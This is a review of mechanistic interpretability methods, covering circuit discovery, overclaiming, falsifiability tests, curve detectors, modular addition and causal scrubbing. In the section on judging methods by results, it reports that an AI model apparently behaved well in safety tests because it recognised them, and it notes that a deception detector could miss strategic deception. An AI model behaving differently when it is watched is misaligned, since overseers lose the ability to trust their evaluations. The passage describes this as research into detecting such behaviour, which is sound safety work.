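Circuits for different wordings still differed under CEAP. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise in the single-sentence circuits can't explain this, because it would have reduced the overlap within groups too. If each template has its own circuit, a circuit averaged over several templates may not describe what the model does on any of them. Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be phrased in countless ways.

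### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

All of these studies change a few choices at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varies them in combination. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit is an obvious candidate for that evidence, but it would be weak evidence if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same model, gave a contradictory account.

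The study used GPT-2 small and the name task, and varied seven choices:

- the objective used to score edges
- the ablation method
- the kind of corrupted prompt
- the metric for evaluating circuits
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the version of the prompts
- the random seed, which decides which prompts the search samples

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan and the decision rules before running the main analysis. One scoring objective crashed in the software library, which eliminated 2,640 of the 18,480 planned combinations. Of the remaining 15,840, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

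Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour mainly happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers.

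Two analyses drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement came from 41.1% of analyses, so both analyses in a pair give it 17% of the time (0.411²). The next most common came from 28.5%, so both give it 8% of the time (0.285²). The other seven statements add 2 percentage points, so pairs agree about 27% of the time. Mahale proposes that regulators accept a statement only if at least 80% of defensible analyses give it, the loosest standard the study considered.

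The circuits also had few edges in common. The median pair scored 4% on the overlap measure that Hanna and colleagues used (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either circuit). This figure overstates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one still scores only 0.1%, and almost a quarter of all pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with one of at least 5,000 edges.

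Circuit size matters just as much for the statements. The table gives the share of pairs of analyses that still disagree when both make the same choice or produce circuits of the same size.

| Held the same | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
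| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

No single choice accounts for the disagreement, so a regulator could not remove it by standardising the metric or the ablation method. Standardising circuit size would help much more, but size is a result of the analysis and not one of the seven choices. The last row is the strongest evidence in the study. Among pairs of circuits with the same number of edges, more than a quarter place the behaviour in different parts of the model, even when the statement concerns only the layers.

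That last figure is also an average over circuit sizes with very different results. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more always led to the same statement. At each smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs led to different statements when the statement included the number of components.

Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of equal size. Random circuits disagreed in 42.3% of pairs and discovered ones in 27.5%, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model. This advantage comes from the smaller circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits agreed more often than discovered ones, because a random set that large touches nearly every component and so nearly always leads to the same statement.

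The study covers one small model from 2019 and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but has not run it, and says the effect of a larger model is hard to predict. The threshold also rejected circuits unevenly across the four evaluation metrics. One metric accounted for 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%, so the 73.2% figure describes this mixture of analyses.

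### Whether different circuits compute different things

Two circuits that share few edges might still perform the same computation. If so, the search returns one of many equivalent descriptions, and differences between circuits are weak evidence about the mechanism.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provide good evidence that this happens. They had models continue a repeated sequence, where the correct output after "A B C D … A B C" is "D", and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They extracted 15 circuits from each of five Pythia models (75 in total), three for each of four frequency bands and three for a mixed control.

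Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for the apparent difference between the circuits for rare and common words. The circuits for rare words were larger, but edges found only in one frequency band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable.

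This negative result could mean that the tests were too weak to detect a difference, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

They also found that some evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them, which might lead other researchers to miss the problem. Keeping them all raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so quite different circuits could all look excellent.

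Mahale answers the objection by checking whether the name-task circuits get the same sentences right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences. Much of that agreement is chance, since two unrelated circuits that are each right 95% of the time, for example, would agree on about 90% of sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 0 is no more agreement than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

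This answer is only partly convincing. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of sentences, which is what guessing between the two names would give, and a third of all the circuits had just 10 edges. If two circuits both fail at the task, neither has captured the model's mechanism, so a lack of correlation between their errors doesn't show that they represent two mechanisms. The largest circuits are better evidence, because they were right about 95% of the time and kappa still stayed below 0.05. But their few errors may come from what the ablation does to the rest of the model.

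Both studies can also be right, because Makou and colleagues varied the words while using one search method, and Mahale varied the method. The objection makes little difference to a regulator, because if one provider reports "early layers" and another reports "late layers" for the same model, their filings conflict even if the circuits compute the same thing.

### How strongly papers word their claims

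This uncertainty matters more when a paper describes its result as "the circuit" for a task. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often the wording goes beyond what the method supports. They placed both the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). A probe, for example, provides evidence of association, but their codebook treats "the model encodes tense" as a counterfactual claim, two levels higher. Activation patching is an intervention, so calling its result "the circuit" is one level too high, because "the" suggests that there is only one.

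By this measure, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. Most of those were one level too high, and 12.4% of all claims were two levels too high. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space isn't the cause. The average rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, at 64%, and was 35% in applied papers.

The figure is much less certain than it looks. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main coding with some human oversight. When it coded the claims again with a fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9%. Other language models gave rates from 34% to 66%. All seven main coders agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of claims. Treating some phrases as convention lowered the main figure to 47.0%.

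The coding also depends on a disputable reading of ordinary words. The codebook places "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors places it at the level of association. Under the checklist, a probing paper that used the word would have no gap. The coders also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues chose this to measure what a hurried reader could take away. They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable, and point to one paper that used strong wording for a result several groups had replicated.

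Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions that papers leave unstated. These are conditions that must hold before the evidence can single out the claimed cause. For the name circuit, one such assumption is that patching doesn't activate a normally inactive route through the model. A faithfulness score can't replace this assumption. In the XOR network, 85 circuits had perfect scores, so the score couldn't single out any one of them.

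Lin and Liu found no section devoted to these assumptions in ten papers chosen by hand to cover four kinds of method, though six of the papers discussed them in part. They also found none in a second set of 30 papers, but this adds little evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, and an abstract wouldn't normally show whether a paper has such a section.

The coders often disagreed about less clear-cut questions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26 for whether a paper at least partly disclosed its assumptions, and 0.43 for whether it offered a validation score in place of an assumption. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as offering such a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

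Researchers may have tested their assumptions even if their paper has no section on them. The audit records no falsifiability test in the paper on the name circuit, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit, found some, and reported them. Lin and Liu ask authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. This is a modest request compared with a new experiment. They take the idea from economics, where a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to state why the data can reveal it. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

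### Judging methods by their results

Some researchers think that a unique and complete explanation is the wrong standard. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) argues that researchers should judge methods by their success on useful tasks. The paper calls these proxy tasks because each stands in for a larger goal that nobody can test directly yet, such as checking whether a future model is safe.

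Their main example is a safety test at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers only partly understood the model, and the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

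For much of 2024, the team at Google DeepMind measured its progress on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately and sparsely they could reconstruct activations. In hindsight, the team learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on SAE features would cope better with new kinds of data, which turned out to be mostly false. Like Lamsiyah and colleagues, the team concluded that SAEs are most useful for exploration.

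This standard avoids several of the problems above. A monitor that detects deception is useful even if another set of neurons would have worked equally well. The standard also still allows understanding as a goal, since a proxy task can be to make a prediction that follows from an explanation, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task may not carry over to new conditions, because two explanations of a model's internals can both be consistent with that success but imply different results elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, steering that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and the SAE probe failure that Google DeepMind describes. In their view, researchers can trust a proxy only as far as it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy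 but fail at the real goal. Ruling those out requires some account of why the method works.

Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends testing on different data. Where such data exist, testing on them is often an easier safeguard than a causal theory, and it is how researchers found the problem with the SAE probes. It helps less with the team's larger goal, because nobody can collect test data from models that don't exist yet.

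In the Sonnet 4.5 example, the 8% is a better estimate of the model's normal behaviour only if subtracting the direction made the model less aware of the test. If the subtraction also disturbed the model in other ways, some of the misaligned behaviour could be a side effect. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such work. A higher rate of misaligned behaviour can't settle which explanation is right, because it would be expected under either.

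## Combining patching, ablation and robustness tests

A result that two rival explanations both predict can't decide between them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, therefore asked researchers to state a hypothesis that could be false, derive a prediction that would fail if it were, and measure the outcome as a number. They illustrate this with four versions of a claim about neurons that respond to a particular feature:

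- Very weak: feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No result could refute this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning here.
- Weak: if feature selectivity matters, networks should contain feature-selective neurons. This could fail, but finding such neurons doesn't show that they do anything.
- Average: if networks need feature selectivity for their best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.
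- Strong: ablating neurons selective for curves, for example, should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and more selective neurons should matter more. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing a curve direction spread over many neurons should do more harm than removing single ones.

The strong version of the hypothesis specifies the images on which performance should drop and states what the rival explanation predicts. Leavitt and Morcos say its two experiments separate necessity from sufficiency, but both remove something, so they test only necessity. A failed prediction also wouldn't clearly refute the hypothesis, because a backup component could hide the effect of an ablation. Even a well-stated hypothesis therefore needs more than one kind of test.

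Leavitt and Morcos also recommend checking that explanations meant for people help them. In one experiment they cite, saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers.

### What each test rules out

| Test | What a positive result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity on held-out data | The unit stood out only because researchers searched many units on the same data | The output may ignore the unit |
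| Ablation with resampled values | The output doesn't depend on anything the unit carries | The unit may carry a related property instead |
| Patching in both directions | The unit is only necessary, or only sufficient, in the runs tested | Other units may be able to do the same job |
| Matched random controls | Any change of the same size would have the same effect | The chosen units may differ from random ones in another way, such as a large constant activation |
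| New inputs | The result depends on the original words or templates | The result may fail on inputs unlike any of those tested |
| Other seeds and metrics | The result depends on one sample or one way of scoring | All the runs may share a flaw |

Random control units are only informative if they match the tested units in number and layer, and if the intervention changes them by a similar amount. When the claim is about what a network learned, researchers also need a control network with random weights.

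### One claim, six tests

Suppose a researcher claims that a unit carries the subject's number in sentences such as "The boy with the keys opens the door". If the claim is right and the model uses the unit, giving the unit its value from a sentence about boys should make the model prefer "open". Changing "keys" to "key" should leave the unit's activation about the same. The researcher could test the claim as follows (all the results are hypothetical):

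1. Record the unit on new sentences with every combination of "boy" or "boys" and "key" or "keys". If it averages 1 for singular subjects and 3 for plural ones, whatever the other noun is, the claim survives. If it follows the other noun instead, the claim is wrong.
2. Resample the unit from sentences whose subject has the same number, then from sentences whose subject has the other number. Only the second should change the verb. If both do equal harm, the effect comes from something other than number. If neither has any effect, even with likely backups ablated too, the claim shrinks to "the subject's number can be read from this unit".
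3. Patch between pairs of sentences that differ only in "boy" and "boys", in both directions. If only the patch from plural to singular sentences changes the verb, the unit may signal plurals and leave singular as the default. If the patches move the logit difference by 15% and never change the verb, the unit is at most one contributor among several.
4. Repeat the patches on random units in the same layer, moving each by the same number of standard deviations. If these change the verb as often, the claim fails.
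5. Try new nouns and new types of sentence. If patching works for "boys" and "teachers" but not for "children", the unit may only register a final "s".
6. Repeat the analysis with other samples of sentences, and count changed verbs as well as measuring logits. If the effect appears in only one sample, the claim fails.

A claim that passed all six tests might read: "In this model, for these kinds of sentences, this unit carries the subject's grammatical number, and changing it is enough to change the verb." Other units might still carry the same information.

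### When several passes are worth more than one

How much several tests add depends on whether they would fail for different reasons. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that each test passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After one test, 16 true claims and 16 false ones remain, so the odds are even. In general,

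new odds = old odds × (pass rate for true claims / pass rate for false claims)

Each independent pass multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so three passes raise them from 1:4 to 16:1.

If the three tests share one flaw, so that every claim that passes the first also passes the other two, the same 16 true and 16 false claims remain and the odds are still even. A partly shared flaw is nearly as bad. If 8 of the 16 false claims pass every further test because of the flaw, and the other claims pass at the usual rates, about 10.2 true claims and 8.3 false ones remain after three tests.

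Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities passed several checks, but the checks shared a flaw because they all set the neurons to zero. Three metrics applied to one patching experiment also share its prompts and replacement values. A resampled ablation, a patch on new prompts and a prediction about what the model will write have much less in common.

Requiring a claim to pass all three tests would reject about half of the true claims (49%). With these numbers, one failure offsets the evidence from one pass. When a claim fails a test, it is therefore often worth finding out which part was wrong before abandoning the rest.

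### Curve detectors

One of the most thorough early studies of individual neurons examined ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, each at a different angle. Four are based on responses:

- Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves.
- Photographs that activate them strongly contain curves.
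- Drawings of curves activate them at the expected angles.
- When a photograph is rotated, one neuron's activation fades as the next one's rises.

The other three are based on the weights. They show how earlier neurons combine into a curve detector, that later neurons for shapes such as circles and spirals take input from it, and that hand-written weights can imitate it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the hand-built neurons responded much like the originals to curves of many sizes and angles.

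*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the response tests. For one neuron, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Clear curves mostly had high activations, and curves at the wrong angle mostly had low ones. Strong activations are rare, so the researchers also weighted images by how much they activated the neuron. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the weighted total. Some of the rest contained faint curves that the labelling had missed.

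The tests have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Many of the photographs that most activated this neuron showed clocks, so photographs alone might have suggested a clock detector. The drawings contained no clocks, yet some activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph. Drawings are unlike ordinary inputs, but the photographs show how the neuron responds to those. Optimised images can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron that responds to random static, for which the optimiser might produce a plain grey square.

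Cammarata and colleagues rightly count the optimised images as causal evidence, but the images are evidence only about what makes the neuron fire. None of the seven arguments involves removing the neurons and measuring the network's errors. The weights show that the next layer uses the neurons, but their effect on the final answer is less well established.

Cammarata and colleagues argue that if every perspective on a neuron agrees, "it's unlikely we're missing something big". Later work mostly supports them, but it has changed the account of the basic parts. Their tests found gaps between the angles that the ten neurons covered. They also found "double curve" neurons, which responded to two angles and partly filled the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others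 filled several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve one. The double-curve feature weakened as the penalty on feature activity increased, so it may have been an error of the autoencoder. Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used a method that groups directions into blocks instead of treating each as a separate feature. They found that the curve neurons all read from one continuous curve manifold, a low-dimensional region of the activation space. On this account, the ten neurons are more like ten readings of one continuous quantity than ten separate parts. The neurons still respond to curves, as first claimed, and the original researchers had already described them as a family with overlapping responses. But no number of tests on single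 neurons would have shown whether neurons were the right units to study.

### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported how a small transformer had learned to do it. The model represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding their angles. On a clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°. That is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model adds the angles using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, on several circles at once, each with its own frequency.

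One circle would separate the right answer from its neighbours only weakly. If each candidate's score is the cosine of its angle from the total, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours, 30° away, score 0.87. On a second circle, where each step is 150°, the right answer again scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, the right answer gets 2 and no other candidate gets more than 1.

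Nanda and colleagues supported this explanation with both structural evidence (periodic patterns in the weights and activations) and interventions (ablations of particular frequencies). But this evidence was about the network they had trained, and other networks turned out to work differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two kinds of circuit that Zhong and colleagues distinguished in 2023. A "clock" circuit adds angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two numbers' representations, while a "pizza" circuit adds the representations as vectors. Both use circles and frequencies, so showing that a network depends on certain frequencies doesn't reveal which circuit it has.

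*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Some neurons in one pizza network that added numbers modulo 59 responded strongly to about every fourth number, which narrows down the answer much as a remainder does. Combining several frequencies identifies a single number.

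The later studies thus confirmed that frequencies matter but found limits to the original explanation. The clock explanation is more informative for a network that adds angles, while the remainder explanation covers more networks in less detail.

### Testing a whole explanation at once

The tests so far examine one part of an explanation at a time. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the whole explanation together:

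1. State what information each component is supposed to carry.
2. For each input, replace each component's activation with its value on another input that has the same information. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, use its value on any input.
3. Measure how much of the network's performance survives.

In the three-unit network, y = A − B + 0 × C, and the answer is "cat" when y exceeds 0.5. Suppose the explanation is that A distinguishes cats and that B and C carry nothing relevant. For a cat picture, scrubbing takes A from another cat picture and B and C from any pictures. This gives y = 5 − 4 = 1, so the answer is still "cat", and the network's answers for the other pictures are also still right. A rival explanation based on selectivity might be that C distinguishes cats and A is irrelevant. Scrubbing would then take A from any picture, and the network would be right only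 half the time.

An explanation can get a perfect scrubbing score and still be uninformative. If the explanation is that every component carries all the information about the input, researchers can't swap anything, so performance can't fall. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing how much the explanation allowed them to replace.

Interchange interventions compare a network with a proposed algorithm. In the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), an algorithm describes a network if the two behave the same way under matching interventions. In one standard task, the network receives two pairs of items and must output "true" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. A candidate algorithm starts by checking whether the first pair matches and stores the answer as a variable.

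For the input A A B B, both pairs match, so the output is "true". If we run the algorithm on A A B B but set its variable for the left pair to the value from C D E E, where the left pair doesn't match, the output becomes "false". We then run the network on A A B B and copy in the activations thought to hold this variable from its run on C D E E. The network should also answer "false". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

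### A map that can fit almost any algorithm

An algorithm's variable may not correspond to a neuron or a direction, so researchers train a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

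- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show why the result is plausible. If every input produces distinct activations, a complex enough map can identify the input from them. If every output has some activation that produces it, the map can also select an activation that gives the output the algorithm requires. The map itself can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

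The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. On the matching task, a nonlinear map reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task, using an algorithm whose variable records the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a nonlinear map fitted the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size.

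Restricting the map to linear functions helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. But some concepts may not be encoded linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may add some computation too. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, a problem researchers had already faced with probes.

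On the name task, the map worked on new sentences with names from its training data but failed on sentences with new names, which exposed the problem. Held-out data is therefore most useful when it removes the particular shortcut the method could have taken. A second check is to try the same kind of map on random models, as Sutter and colleagues did.

### Tests against known answers

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know. InterpBench, published in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to implement known circuits. The training uses interchange interventions to make chosen components follow the intended algorithm, and it discourages other components from affecting the output. Researchers can then compare the circuit a method finds with the intended one. A method that succeeds on these transformers may still fail on language models, whose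 mechanisms nobody designed.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits and for locating an algorithm's variables. It mostly uses ordinary language models, whose full mechanisms nobody knows, so it mainly compares how well methods predict the effects of interventions. Among the methods for locating variables, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons.

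In genomics, a different kind of known answer comes from experiments that have recorded where many motifs are. Motifs are short patterns in DNA that proteins called transcription factors attach to. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, trained three models to predict whether five transcription factors would bind to a DNA sequence. They then compared five methods that score how much each position mattered to a prediction.

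The methods often gave contradictory explanations. The average rank correlation between two methods' scores ranged from −0.021 to 0.373. The two most similar methods shared about 13 of their 20 most important positions. Their overlap score was 0.494, which is the number of shared positions divided by the number that appear on at least one of the two lists. The paper misreads this score as agreement on fewer than half of the 20 positions. The disagreement is still substantial, since this was the closest pair.

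Agreement between methods is also weak evidence when they work in similar ways. The two methods with the highest correlation both change the input and measure how the prediction changes, and the two with the highest overlap both divide up the difference between the predictions for a sequence and a baseline.

In one model, all five methods recovered the motifs reasonably well for CTCF, a protein with a long, clear motif, but almost always highlighted the wrong positions for SP1 and TBP. These two proteins bind in regions unusually rich in certain DNA letters, and the model may have learned to recognise those regions instead of the motifs. If so, an explanation that highlights the region would describe the model correctly even though it misses the motif. Comparing explanations with known motifs can therefore test whether they reveal the biology, but can't by itself show whether they describe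 the model correctly.

Zhou, Huang and Li also used a language model to review 3,575 genomics papers. It classified 86% as using a single interpretability method and most as reporting one to three successful examples. They recommend using at least three methods of different types, comparing them with random scores, and reporting results for the whole test set. Their advice to stop if methods strongly disagree is less convincing, because two methods can disagree when they measure different things, as ablation and patching do. When methods disagree, there is good reason not to rely on an explanation until someone finds out why.

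### What combining tests costs

Patching all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small in both directions, on 1,000 pairs of prompts, takes 288,000 patched runs. Adding five random controls per head raises the total to about 1.7 million. For five shortlisted heads, the same tests with controls take 60,000 runs. A shortlist greatly reduces computing, but it can leave out backup components that look unimportant on their own. Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions can also require people to judge the outputs. Cammarata and colleagues spent months on the curve neurons, though they had expected to spend a week.

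Every test also adds choices. If each of six tests has two reasonable settings, the analysis has 2⁶ = 64 possible versions. Mahale's study of GPT-2 small showed how often such choices lead to different conclusions.

The most serious risk is that researchers report only the tests that agree. With the same illustrative numbers as before, a false claim has a 0.8% chance of passing three independent tests chosen in advance. If a researcher runs six tests and reports any three that passed, the chance rises to 9.9%. True claims nearly always pass at least three of the six, so the odds that the claim is true are about 2.5 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. If exactly three passed, the failures cancel out the passes and the odds return to 1 to 4, their value before testing, but a reader who sees only the passes would still calculate 16 to 1.

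Researchers can reduce this risk by registering their tests and pass marks in advance, as Mahale did, and by publishing every result. For laboratory experiments, Zhou, Huang and Li recommend randomly sampling what to test from the full range of a method's scores. Researchers who test only the highest-scoring cases would learn little about how often the method misses something that matters.
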